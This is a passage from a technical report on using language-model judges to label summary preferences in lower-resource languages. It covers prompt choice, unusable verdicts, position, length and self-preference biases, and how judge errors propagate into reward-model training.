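|---|---|---|---|
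| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.3 (100%) | 42.5 (100%) | 40.5 (100%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.6 (100%) | 24.1 (100%) | 24.7 (100%) |
| Phi-4-mini | 38.4 (99%) | 17.5 (52%) | 29.9 (100%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.6 (99%) | 12.0 (31%) | 9.3 (21%) |

Phi-4-mini ranked second of the twelve judges in English with the expert prompt, but eleventh with the definitions prompt, which the main results use for English. Its low rank in the main English results was therefore partly due to the prompt, although in Yorùbá it failed with all three prompts.

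In every language, the best judge for overall quality changed across the three prompts. Chance alone could have reordered the leading judges, because they were often within a point of each other and Mikhailov and colleagues collected only one answer per request. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for a drop from second place to eleventh.

### English instructions, target-language instructions or translation

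The developer also has to choose the language of the prompt. One option is to keep the instructions in English and insert the Swahili article and summaries. The judge then gets the full original text, and an English-oriented model probably follows English instructions best. But the criteria may carry over English ideas of good style, or even require correct English, as in Lee and colleagues' prompt.

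Another option is to write the whole prompt in Swahili. This also preserves the text, but the instructions are then in the judge's weaker language. The criteria can shift in meaning too, since "coherent" or "natural" may have no exact Swahili equivalent.

The remaining option is to translate the article and summaries into English before judging. A translator will usually turn clumsy Swahili into acceptable English, which removes fluency errors and differences in tone and register, so translation would be a poor choice for a developer who wants the summariser to write better Swahili. The false claim that the whole hospital is closing would probably remain in the translation, and translating might even help the judge catch it by removing the smooth phrasing that could have misled it. However, a translation error can make an accurate summary look false.

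Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) compared all three arrangements in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*. Their human ratings of non-English text cover machine translations into African languages, not summaries, and their judges scored one text at a time from 1 to 5. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each judge's scores and human scores on about 12,600 translations.

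| Prompt | Aya Expanse 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English instructions | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.335 |
| Target-language instructions | 0.219 | 0.455 | 0.414 | 0.356 |
| Translate into English, then judge | 0.244 | 0.331 | 0.266 | 0.250 |
| English instructions with an expert role | 0.404 | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.366 |

Translating first lowered the correlation for every judge, by 0.08 to 0.13 compared with plain English instructions. The source sentences were in English, so the judge could compare English with English, which should have suited this method. But the prompt told the judge itself to translate the text mentally, state its understanding and then score it, all in one answer. A judge that reads Yorùbá badly will also translate it badly, so a dedicated translator might do better. The correlations also don't separate errors of meaning from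 errors of language, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from fluency errors that disappear in translation.

Instructions in the target language gave Gemma its highest correlation and Aya its lowest, while the two Qwen models hardly changed. Aya's result may be surprising, given its multilingual training. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that target-language prompts may disrupt what Aya learned in training, but their experiment doesn't test this. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated prompts. Bad translations could explain part of Aya's result, but not all of it, because Gemma did well with the same prompts.

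The expert-role prompt described the judge as a professional translator experienced in assessing the language pair. It gave the best result for three of the four judges, though only by a small margin for Qwen 2.5 32B. For Aya, the two English prompts differed by 0.08, so the wording of English instructions can matter nearly as much as whether the instructions are in English.

All these correlations pool several languages, and translations into some are much better than into others, so a judge can raise its correlation just by scoring the better-translated languages higher.

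Mehrabi and colleagues also had the judges score human-written summaries. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in these scores, and the choice of prompting strategy for 6%. The interaction between them accounted for another 17%, meaning that a strategy that raised one judge's scores left another's unchanged or lowered them. Compared with a plain English prompt, target-language instructions raised Gemma's average score across all tasks by 0.83 points and lowered Aya's by 0.32. In Yorùbá, Aya's average fell by 2.16 points on a five-point scale. Gemma's rise was partly due to its unusually low scores with the plain prompt.

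A change in average score needn't affect preference labels, but scores clustered near one end of the scale produce more ties. The prompt's language also affected how much judges' scores varied between languages. For summaries, the standard deviation of the languages' average scores was 3% of the mean with the plain English prompt and 10% with prompts in the target language. The summaries were all human-written references, so most of that increase probably came from the judges rather than the texts.

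*PRIMEAPE* translated every prompt into the language of the answers, so it can't show whether English or target-language instructions work better. About a quarter of the Yorùbá verdicts were unusable with each of the three prompts. English instructions might have lowered that share, or the judges might have struggled just as much with the Yorùbá answers themselves.

### Reasons, separate criteria and worked examples

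The common advice to ask a judge for an explanation before it chooses comes largely from English experiments. Lee and colleagues found that this raised agreement on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5% with the basic prompt and from 77.4% to 78.0% with the detailed one. Generating 16 explanations for each pair and averaging the resulting preferences lowered agreement to 76.2% when the sampling was slightly random and to 72.8% when it was much more random. The single explanation used for comparison was generated without randomness, so the random sampling, rather than the averaging, may have caused the drop.

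Mikhailov and colleagues tested reasons in seven languages. They also tested whether a judge does better when it assesses all five criteria in one request or each in a request of its own. These are the average macro-F1 scores:

| | Verdict only | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| All five criteria in one request | 38.3 | 39.6 |
| One request per criterion | 38.1 | 36.6 |

The gain from reasons in the top row comes mostly from judges giving more usable answers. The three judges with the most unusable verdicts improved by 7.0 points on average, while six of the other nine got worse. The average effect was zero for the seven judges that nearly always gave a usable verdict. The effect also varied by language, from +4.8 in Spanish to −1.7 in French, with no change in Yorùbá.

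Splitting the criteria into separate requests made little difference by itself. When judges were also asked for reasons, separate requests led to lower agreement than a single request for all twelve judges and in all seven languages, though the drop in Yorùbá was small enough to be chance. The explanations were twice as long in separate requests, and a judge that writes more about one criterion may find some small difference and name a winner where the annotator saw none. The results partly fit this explanation. In separate requests, asking for reasons lowered agreement by 4.6 points on truthfulness, where most human labels are ties, but raised it by 0.3 points on overall quality, where few are. Agreement on safety, which has even more ties, fell by only 1.7 points, so tie rates alone can't explain the differences.

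The specimen prompt has one question about overall quality, so the +0.3 is the most relevant figure. That figure gives a developer little reason to expect explanations to improve the labels, at least on chatbot answers. The result for English summaries is more encouraging, but the gain was about one point, and explanations make each verdict slower and more expensive.

Step-by-step reasoning might still make scores more consistent between languages. Mehrabi and colleagues report that it gave the most even scores of any strategy, with a standard deviation across languages of 3.6% of the mean, compared with 13.5% for the plain prompt. That comparison overstates the benefit of reasoning, because they didn't use it on translations, where scores varied most between languages. On summaries alone, the figures were 2.1% with reasoning and 3.1% with the plain prompt. Reasoning also changed what the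 judges penalised. Their scores for covering the main ideas averaged about 3.0 with reasoning and 3.5 to 3.8 without it, although their overall scores for summaries were higher with reasoning than with any other strategy.

Worked examples are meant to show the judge what a good choice looks like, but in English they mostly lowered its agreement with human raters. In Lee and colleagues' study, adding one example to the detailed prompt lowered PaLM 2's agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 76.2%, and adding eight lowered it to 69.8%. The team also tried ten different random examples with the basic prompt, and none did better than no example, so a poor choice of examples doesn't seem to explain the drop. On harmlessness, however, two examples raised agreement from 69.4% to 72.1%. Examples also helped two judges pass Calderon and colleagues' test on English summaries. They may help a judge that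 knows little Swahili more than they helped PaLM 2 in English, but someone has to write or label them, and those pairs can't then be used in the test.

### Answers that can't be used

Some of a judge's answers contain no verdict. The judge may discuss both summaries without choosing, give two conflicting choices, or copy "1, 2 or Tie" back from the prompt. Mikhailov and colleagues extracted verdicts with a program that accepted harmless departures from the format, such as "Response A" instead of "A", but didn't infer preferences from free text. The program recovered 90.5% of the expected verdicts, but only 76.9% of answers followed the requested format exactly, so a stricter program would have made the same judges look considerably worse.

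The weakest judges gave usable verdicts much less often (62.7% of the time for Phi-4-mini, 73.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 74.3% for Llama 3.1 8B). The output format may be part of the problem, because two of the three prompts ended with lines such as "Relevance: A/B/Tie" for the judge to complete, and a judge that copies such a line unchanged gives no verdict. These were the two prompts with which Qwen2.5-7B mostly failed in English.

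How the researcher scores these failures can change the result more than the choice of judge. Suppose a judge gives a usable verdict on 130 of the 200 Swahili pairs and agrees with the reader on 91 of them. Agreement is 91/130, or 70%, if the other 70 pairs are dropped, and 91/200, or 45.5%, if they are counted as errors. Deciding each one by coin toss would give about 63%.

The same thing happens with real judges. The last column here divides *PRIMEAPE*'s published raw agreement in Yorùbá by the share of usable verdicts.

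| Judge | Usable verdicts | Agreement, failures counted as errors | Agreement, failures dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.5% | 56.7% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.4% | 51.2% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.5% | 37.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.8% | 19.3% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9% | 5.9% | 46% |

Judge rankings can change depending on whether unusable answers are dropped or counted as errors. DeepSeek-V3 is behind GPT-4o-mini by one method and ahead by the other. Llama 3.1 8B moves from last place to well ahead of Qwen2.5-7B because of about one verdict in eight. Mehrabi and colleagues dropped unusable answers, while Mikhailov and colleagues counted them as errors, which is another reason not to compare figures across the two studies.

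The right method depends on how the developer uses the verdicts. A developer who discards unusable answers and sends the judge more pairs will train only on the usable ones, so the last column is closer to the quality of the labels. That column can still mislead if failures are more common on certain pairs. A judge that fails on long articles, for example, would leave the reward model with few long articles to learn from. If the developer needs a verdict on every pair, the failures have to count. Reporting the share of usable verdicts next to the agreement figure lets readers calculate the result under either method.

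Reading the judge's probabilities for "1" and "2" instead of its text, as Lee and colleagues did, always produces a label, but it can hide the judge's failure to give either answer. If the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.03 and "2" a probability of 0.01, rescaling turns them into 0.75 and 0.25. This looks like a fairly confident preference for summary 1, although the judge was 96% likely to write something else. Recording the sum of the two probabilities before rescaling would reveal the problem.

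### Choosing the prompt before the test

A developer who tries several prompts on the 200 pairs and reports the best result will overstate the judge's agreement. Suppose ten prompts would each agree with readers 65% of the time in the long run. On 200 pairs, some will do better by luck, and the winner will exceed 65% by about

$$1.54\,\sqrt{1-c}\;\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{200}}$$

on average, where 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten independent standard normal values and $c$ is the correlation between the prompts' scores. With unrelated scores the excess is about 5 points. Prompts for the same judge share most of their verdicts, and with a correlation of 0.75 the excess falls to about 2.6 points. That is still more than the whole gain that Lee and colleagues got from better prompting.

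Their own 78% was the highest score among eleven prompts, measured on the same pairs they used to compare the prompts. With 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, luck can have added at most one percentage point. Mikhailov and colleagues acknowledge that they also chose their prompts using the pairs on which they reported results. They had only three candidates and chose one per language for all judges, so this probably raised the scores very little. It may have lowered the small models' scores, because each judge's vote for a prompt depended only on its usable verdicts. A prompt could therefore win in English even though Qwen2.5-7B gave a usable verdict with it less than a third of the time.

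The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of labelled pairs and report agreement on another. Setting aside 50 of the 200 pairs for the choice widens the margin of error on the reported agreement slightly, from 6.6 points to 7.6. Fifty pairs are too few to separate prompts that differ by a point or two, but enough to identify a bad one. Measuring the share of usable answers requires no human labels, so the developer can check that first on any number of unlabelled pairs. Testing ten prompts on 200 pairs, each in both orders, would cost about $7 at the rate Mikhailov and colleagues paid, which was at least $660 for 396,900 requests.

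Before looking at the test pairs, the developer should record the exact version of the judge, the full prompt and its language, the randomness setting, the rules for extracting a verdict, the treatment of ties and unusable answers, and the agreement measure. The developer should not rely on a prompt because it worked in a neighbouring language. Hindi and Urdu speakers can understand each other, but the expert prompt, which Mikhailov and colleagues selected for Hindi, scored 4.2 points below either alternative in Urdu. The developer should also choose and test the prompt again after changing the judge, since the instructions that worked best for Gemma worked worst for Aya.

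## Position, length and self-preference biases

Even with a well-chosen prompt, a judge may pick a summary because it came first, is longer or resembles the judge's own writing. Position bias is the easiest of these to detect, since a developer can swap the order of two summaries without changing their text.

### The swap test

The developer gives the judge each pair of summaries twice, reversing their order the second time. A simple measure of position bias is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same position both times, and so a different summary each time. Many studies, including *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), instead report consistency, the share of verdicts that stay the same. If the judge can answer "Tie", the two figures may not add up to 100%, because it can pick a winner in one order and call a tie in the other.

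Lee and colleagues ran the test on English summaries of Reddit posts with three sizes of PaLM 2. The large model chose the same slot both times on 18% of pairs, the small model on 21% and the extra-small model on 56%. In those cases, the large model chose the first slot 94% of the time, while the small model chose the second 91% of the time and the extra-small model 99%. A judge choosing at random would also choose the same slot twice on half of the pairs, but it would choose each slot equally often. The extra-small model's 56% therefore comes almost entirely from a preference for the second slot.

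Newer small models still show position bias. On English chatbot conversations, Norman and colleagues measured how far the win rate of the response shown first was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. A developer therefore can't assume that a cheaper model from the same family is equally balanced.

The direction of position bias is hard to predict, even for a single model. In *BayesJudge* (2026), judges saw pairs of English news summaries in both orders. GPT-4o-mini chose the second slot both times on 273 pairs and the first slot both times on only 27. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the counts were 794 and 1. But GPT-4o-mini favoured the first slot when Mikhailov and colleagues tested it on chatbot answers, and Yin (2026) found in *Does the Judge Prefer English?* that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first of two English answers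 52.5% of the time. The task and the prompt seem to matter as much as the model.

### What position bias costs in agreement

Suppose that a share $q$ of a judge's verdicts depends only on position, that the order of the summaries is random, and that the other verdicts match a reader's choice 80% of the time. The position-driven verdicts match half the time by luck, so

$$\text{agreement} = 0.8(1-q) + \frac{q}{2}$$

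At the large PaLM 2 model's 18% this gives 75%, and at the extra-small model's 56% it gives 63%. The loss for the large model is only about 5 points because half of its position-driven verdicts happen to be right. (Using the swap-test share as $q$ assumes that the judge's answers don't vary between identical requests. Running some pairs twice in the same order would check this.)

A fixed order can do more damage without lowering agreement. Suppose a developer compares human-written summaries with a model's, always puts the human one first, and uses a judge biased towards the first slot. If readers like both kinds equally, agreement is still 75% at $q$ = 0.18, but the judge now chooses the human summary on 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.5 = 59% of pairs. At $q$ = 0.56, it chooses the human summary on 78%. The judge makes just as many mistakes with a random order, but they favour each side equally, whereas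 with a fixed order they all favour one side. Collecting more labels then makes the false preference look more certain.

When both summaries come from the same model, it is safe to show them in the order the model generated them, because that order is arbitrary. Sorting them by length, probability or the summariser's training stage can bias the comparison, because position is then tied to that property.

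A fixed order can also distort measured agreement with human raters. If the text the human rater preferred always comes first in the test set, a judge with $q$ = 0.18 scores 84% if it favours the first position and 66% if it favours the second. Both would score 75% with a random order.

Something similar may have affected *PRIMEAPE* slightly. Where the annotators named a winner, they chose answer A 58% to 64% of the time on every criterion except safety. They may have had a position bias, or the better answers may have appeared more often as A. Either would raise the score of a judge that favours the first answer. When Mikhailov and colleagues reversed the order, the judges' average macro-F1 fell a little, from 38.3 to 37.5. Shuffling the summaries for the human readers as well as the judge avoids the problem.

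### Does the bias grow in lower-resource languages?

We might expect the order of the answers to affect a judge more when it understands less of the text, because it has less information to base its choice on. The low consistency that Fu and Liu found in low-resource languages fits this expectation, but they didn't measure the effect of order.

Mikhailov and colleagues did, for twelve judges in seven languages. Their position score counts 1 when the first answer wins, −1 when the second wins and 0 for a tie, averaged over both orders, so a judge with no lean scores 0. These are the averages over judges and criteria:

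| Language | Position score | First slot won twice | Second slot won twice | Verdict unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +0.21 | 18.9% | 2.2% | 60.3% |
| Norwegian | +0.20 | 16.9% | 2.9% | 59.1% |
| Spanish | +0.20 | 17.4% | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Urdu | +0.11 | 11.5% | 2.2% | 73.4% |
| French | +0.09 | 14.4% | 6.1% | 64.6% |
| Yorùbá | +0.08 | 13.0% | 7.4% | 65.6% |
| Hindi | +0.07 | 12.3% | 5.8% | 71.1% |

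The bias was strongest in English and less than half as strong in Yorùbá and Hindi. Sampling error doesn't explain the gap, since the confidence intervals for the three languages with the strongest bias don't overlap with those for French, Yorùbá and Hindi.

The texts might explain some of it. Annotators called only 2% of Hindi pairs a tie on overall quality, so the better answer may usually have been obvious, leaving order little influence. But this explanation doesn't fit Urdu, where a third of the pairs were ties on overall quality and the judges were more consistent than in any other language. Missing verdicts are a bigger concern in Yorùbá, because the table includes only pairs with usable verdicts in both orders. This excludes many Yorùbá verdicts from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the judges with the strongest leans overall (+0.48 and +0.30).

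The position score also varied by criterion. It was highest for relevance (+0.20), followed by safety (+0.17), truthfulness (+0.14), overall quality (+0.12) and naturalness (+0.06). For naturalness, the same slot won twice on 22% of pairs, as often as for overall quality, but the second slot took a larger share of those wins, which partly explains the low score.

A judge can therefore score near zero and still change its verdict on many pairs. Qwen3-32B scored −0.01 but kept its verdict on only 68% of pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.01 and kept 87%.

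Yin's experiment suggests the opposite, and it has the advantage of using the same pairs in every language. A model translated 419 pairs of English answers, in which one answer follows the instruction better, into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Reversing the order of the answers changed the verdict on 12.1% of English pairs, 14.9% of Chinese pairs and 18.1% of mixed pairs, and all four judges showed this rise. The translations may have blurred some differences between the answers. The result suggests that judges can become less stable outside English, but not that scarce data is the reason, because Chinese is not a lower-resource language.

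The only direct test in Swahili is very small. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) took ten good answers in each of four languages, damaged them in various ways, and asked a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B to choose between each original and its damaged copy. When the order of the two answers was swapped, the verdict stayed the same on 63% of English pairs, 67% of Hindi, 64% of Arabic and 48% of Swahili. The Swahili judgments were better than the coin flips KC likens them to. The judge was 66% accurate, and if it declared no ties, it was right in both orders on 40% of pairs and wrong in both on 8%, whereas a coin would give 25% each. It also showed little overall preference for either position, so the problem was instability more than position bias.

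The evidence doesn't support a general rule that position bias grows as a language's resources shrink. In *PRIMEAPE*, the choice of judge mattered more than the language, with judges' average scores running from −0.07 for GPT-5 to +0.48 for Qwen2.5-7B. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025) found a similar pattern in a different task, answering questions from supplied passages, where Qwen generally did best with the relevant passage at the end of the prompt and Llama with it at the start, whatever the language. The swap test requires no human ratings, so a developer can run it on unlabelled summaries to measure position bias for a particular judge and language.

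### Remedies for position bias

The table compares three remedies for the judge above, with $q$ = 0.18.

| Remedy | Judge calls per label kept | Agreement with readers | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each pair once, in random order | 1 | 75% | Position-driven verdicts remain as random errors |
| Judge both orders and average | 2 | 75%, possibly more if probabilities are available | Labels move towards a draw |
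| Judge both orders and discard pairs that change | 2.4 | 80% of the pairs kept | Close pairs are under-represented |

Random order is the cheapest and removes no mistakes. It only stops them from all favouring one side.

If the judge answers only "1" or "2", averaging its verdicts over both orders produces a draw whenever the same slot wins twice. Counting a draw as half right gives the same 75% as judging each pair once in a random order, but takes twice as many judge calls. Running both orders also shows the developer which verdicts depended on order.

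Averaging can achieve more when the judge's probabilities are available. In the hospital example, the first slot won in both orders, yet the averaged label of 0.6 still favours summary 1. More generally, let $d$ be the judge's preference for summary 1 on the log-odds scale and $b$ its lean towards the first slot. The averaged label is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(d+b) + \sigma(d-b)\big]$$

which is above one half exactly when $d$ is positive, however large $b$ is. This holds only if the lean is equally strong in both orders. A large lean also weakens the label. With $d$ = 0.5 the label is 0.62 when there is no lean and 0.52 when $b$ = 3, so a heavily biased judge produces labels that are nearly draws.

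Discarding the pairs whose verdict changes when the order is swapped gives the cleanest labels but a skewed sample. In *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025), a model compared pairs of scientific papers, and its verdicts stayed the same after the swap more often when the papers' review scores were further apart. The effect was weak, but two summaries from one summariser are often close in quality, and a developer would tend to lose those pairs. At $q$ = 0.56, discarding also takes 4.5 calls per label.

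The choice between random order, averaging and discarding shouldn't depend on cost. At the rate Mikhailov and colleagues paid, 10,000 labels would cost about $17 with a random order, $33 with averaging and $41 with discarding (or $76 if $q$ were 0.56). Full news articles would make the prompts longer and more expensive, but the labels would still cost much less than human ones.

None of these remedies helps a judge that can't distinguish better text from worse. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between answers to exam questions in 15 languages and averaged accuracy over both answer orders. The judges were still most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yorùbá, where two of the open models scored little better than chance.

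### Longer summaries

Swapping the order can't reveal length bias, because a judge that always chose the longer summary would choose the same one in both orders. Discarding inconsistent pairs can even slightly increase the share of verdicts decided by length. If position decides 18% of verdicts and length decides another 10%, discarding the position-driven verdicts raises length's share to 12%.

Readers often prefer longer texts too, sometimes for good reason, since a longer summary can cover more of the article. A judge therefore has a length bias only if it favours length more than they do. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, measured this on English conversations with a chatbot, for which human choices were available. Their measure is

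$$P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{human chose shorter}) - P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{human chose longer})$$

A judge that always picks the longer conversation scores 1, and one that picks at random scores 0. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. GPT-4's score means that if it disagreed with people on 15% of the pairs where they chose the longer conversation, it would disagree on about 48% of those where they chose the shorter one.

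In a separate test on English creative writing, Saito and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers from a single model, showing it each pair in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as draws. GPT-4 still favoured longer answers, and almost always did so when the difference in length was large. No people rated these answers, so the longer ones may have been better. The result also may not apply to summaries. Saito and colleagues cite earlier work on news summaries in which GPT-4 preferred shorter texts for faithfulness and coverage, mainly when it scored them one at a time.

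*PRIMEAPE* extends the comparison to seven languages and newer judges. The table counts ties as half a choice for each answer.

| Language | Annotators chose the longer answer | Judges chose the longer answer | Difference in points, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian | 52.7% | 61.6% | +8.9 |
| Spanish | 53.6% | 62.5% | +8.9 |
| Urdu | 63.9% | 72.1% | +8.1 |
| English | 53.9% | 61.4% | +7.5 |
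| French | 60.5% | 63.6% | +3.1 |
| Yorùbá | 59.5% | 58.8% | −0.7 |
| Hindi | 77.0% | 74.2% | −2.8 |

Ten of the twelve judges favoured longer answers more than the annotators did. For overall quality, this excess was zero when the two answers' lengths were within 25% of each other, but reached 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Among the criteria, the excess was largest for naturalness (6.5 points) and smallest for relevance (1.4 points).

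A simple difference in percentages can hide a length bias, so the judges may be biased in Yorùbá and Hindi even though they look unbiased. Hindi annotators chose the longer answer 77% of the time. A judge that ignored length and reversed a random fifth of their choices would pick the longer answer only 66% of the time, 11 points less often. The real judges were only 3 points below the annotators, so some preference for longer answers probably offset their other mistakes. The same calculation for Yorùbá predicts a shortfall of 4 points, compared with the 0.7 that Mikhailov and colleagues found. Saito and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because random reversals add equally to both of its error rates when those rates start out equal.

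KC tested this more directly by pairing each answer with a copy padded with repeated sentences. The padding added nothing, so choosing the padded copy was always a mistake. Qwen2.5-7B made this mistake in 3 of 40 English verdicts, 7 of 40 each in Arabic and Swahili, and 10 of 40 in Hindi. The samples are tiny, but the results are a reason not to rely on a length test in English alone.

With 200 labelled Swahili pairs, a developer can calculate the judge's agreement separately for pairs where the reader chose the longer summary and pairs where the reader chose the shorter one. If these groups have 120 and 80 pairs and agreement is around 65%, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points. A sample this size is large enough to detect a length bias as large as GPT-4's in 2023, but not one of a few points. Pairing summaries of similar length prevents much of this bias.

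### Machine-written summaries

Swapping the order of two texts can't remove a preference for a certain kind of author either, because each text keeps its author's style in both positions. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine-written summaries, using 562 English texts from news sites and a how-to collection. To limit the effect of length, they kept only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked the models for about 100 words. They gave each pair in both orders to nine small judge models, most with between 1 and 12 billion parameters, and counted a win only if the judge chose the same summary both times.

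The judges rarely chose the human summary. As the two summaries shared fewer words and phrases, all but the smallest judge favoured the machine-written one more strongly. When the summaries were similar, the judges more often chose by position. Gemma 3 12B leaned towards the last summary and Mistral 7B towards the first, but both had a similar preference for machine-written text, even when a model with only 1 billion parameters wrote it.

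Fang and colleagues didn't ask people which summaries were better, so human readers might have made the same choices. The experiment shows that a preference for machine-written summaries can persist in a swap test, but not that the preference is wrong. There is some evidence of a mismatch with human raters in other languages, since GPT-4 rated human summaries in Chinese and Indonesian less favourably, relative to model summaries, than the raters in the study by Forde and colleagues did.

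Mikhailov and colleagues used human labels for their chatbot answers to test whether judges favour related models more than people do. They calculated how much more often a judge chose a related model's answers than the annotators did, then subtracted the same excess for six unrelated judges. The difference was positive, at 5.2 to 11.0 points, for nine of twelve pairings of judge and related model. They pooled the six languages other than English, so they give no separate figure for Hindi or Yorùbá.

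Length bias could account for some of this apparent self-preference. GPT-4o-mini had the strongest length bias of any judge. In the six other languages, where its own answers were the longest on average, it favoured them by 10.0 points. In English, where GPT-4's answers were the shortest, it disfavoured them by 7.0 points. GPT-5 had the largest apparent self-preference, favouring those GPT-4 answers by 11.0 points, but it was also the only judge that chose longer English answers less often than the annotators did. Subtracting the unrelated judges' excess removes only the length bias that all the judges share.

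In preference training, a judge's bias towards machine-written text matters most in languages where the summariser writes badly. A developer may add human-written summaries to the pairs in those languages as examples of good writing, and a biased judge would mark many of them as the worse summary. The developer should therefore have human readers label these pairs, or at least a sample of them.

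## What weak agreement does to a reward model

In the Swahili example, the judge agreed with the reader on 65% of pairs. If the reader was always right, 35% of the judge's labels are wrong. If the reader erred independently on 20% of pairs, 25% of the judge's labels are wrong. Training a reward model can still work at either error rate if the mistakes are random, though it takes many more labels, but the model will learn any pattern in the mistakes.

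### Random errors

Let $p$ be the probability that a reader prefers summary 1, and suppose that the judge reports a reader's choice but flips it with probability $e$. The judge then reports summary 1 with probability

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With $p$ = 0.9 and $e$ = 0.35, $p'$ is 0.62. In the Bradley-Terry model the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, so the learned gap shrinks from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. The better summary still gets the higher reward, because when $e$ is below one half, $p'$ is above one half whenever $p$ is.

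Flipping a fraction $e$ of the labels at random multiplies a summary's lead over an even split by $1-2e$, while the random scatter in an average of $n$ labels falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. To make the smaller lead stand out as clearly as before, the developer needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels.

| Share of labels flipped | Observed preference when $p$ = 0.9 | Learned reward gap | Labels needed, nearly even pairs | Labels needed, pairs with $p$ = 0.9 |
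|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 4× | 9× |
| 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 11× | 29× |
| 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 100× | 276× |

The formula holds for pairs in which the two responses are preferred almost equally often, and gives a lower bound for other pairs. When one response is almost always preferred, clean labels vary little, so most of the variation comes from flipped labels.

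At the prices Lee and colleagues gave, a human label cost 11 times as much as a model label, so a judge with 35% random errors would have had no price advantage over human raters who made no errors. Judges are far cheaper now. At the rate Mikhailov and colleagues paid, 110,000 labels would cost less than $200. The labels have to come from new pairs, though, because a judge given the same pair again will mostly repeat its mistake.

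All of this assumes that the judge is equally likely to err on every pair, whatever the article and whichever summary is better, and that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. It also assumes that readers' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the reward model learns the general trend in the labels without memorising individual ones. A large model can memorise labels if it sees the same pairs many times.

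Even then the fit isn't perfect. Suppose summary A leads B by 2.20 and B leads C by 2.20, so that A leads C by 4.39. With 35% of labels flipped, the observed gaps are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.60. No three rewards can produce those gaps, because the first two would put A ahead of C by 0.98. The reward model can only approximate these gaps, and it will understate large differences in quality more than small ones.

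Smaller gaps also weaken the next stage of training. At its optimum, reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the odds of one summary over another by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. With $\beta$ = 1, a gap of 2.20 multiplies the odds of the better summary by nine, and a gap of 0.49 multiplies them by only 1.6. The developer can lower $\beta$ to compensate, but this also increases the effect of the reward model's mistakes.

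### Systematic errors

Suppose the judge favours longer summaries. On a certain kind of pair, readers prefer the shorter summary by a reward gap of 0.5, so 62% of them would choose it. The judge's bias adds 1 point to the longer summary's reward, which turns the gap into −0.5, so the judge chooses the shorter summary only 38% of the time. From 100 such pairs, a developer would estimate the judge's rate at 38%, give or take 10 percentage points. With 10,000 pairs, the margin would shrink to 1 percentage point. The extra labels would make the reward model's estimate more precise, but it would still be centred on the judge's 38% rather than the readers' 62%.

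If a judge can't recognise grammatical faults, its choices between texts that differ only in grammar are random, so $e$ is 0.5 and no number of labels is enough. The reward model learns nothing about grammar from these pairs. Training on its scores then doesn't push the summariser towards better Swahili, and the summariser's grammar may get worse if a clumsy construction lets it fit in more facts. If the judge also favours smooth phrasing, as in the hospital example, the reward model may learn to score a fluent false claim above a clumsy true one.

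A bias that decides only a few labels can still have a large effect later, because reinforcement learning trains the summariser to do whatever raises the reward. If longer summaries score slightly higher on every article, the summariser can gain reward every time by writing more. Stiennon and colleagues ran into this problem even with human labels, and a biased judge would give the summariser more to exploit.

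Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, may have seen a reward model's biases hold back training in Danish. They trained a 9-billion-parameter European language model on pairs of its own answers that a reward model had scored in advance. Its average on Danish tests rose by about 0.6 points and stayed there. When the reward model instead scored new answers throughout training, the average stayed within 0.2 points of its starting value. They suggest that scoring during training amplified the reward model's biases, but they didn't test this explanation. That version also used 16 answers per prompt instead of 64.

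### Telling the two apart

One agreement figure can't show which kind of error a judge makes. Suppose the Swahili reader chose the longer summary in 120 of the 200 pairs and the shorter in 80. These two judges have the same overall agreement:

| Pairs on which the judge agrees | Reader chose longer (120) | Reader chose shorter (80) | All (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with random errors | 78 (65%) | 52 (65%) | 130 (65%) |
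| Judge that favours length | 110 (92%) | 20 (25%) | 130 (65%) |

If the developer shuffles which summary is called A, both judges also have an expected kappa of 0.30. With enough labels, a reward model trained on the first judge's choices would rank summaries roughly as the reader does, but one trained on the second's would learn to prefer long summaries.

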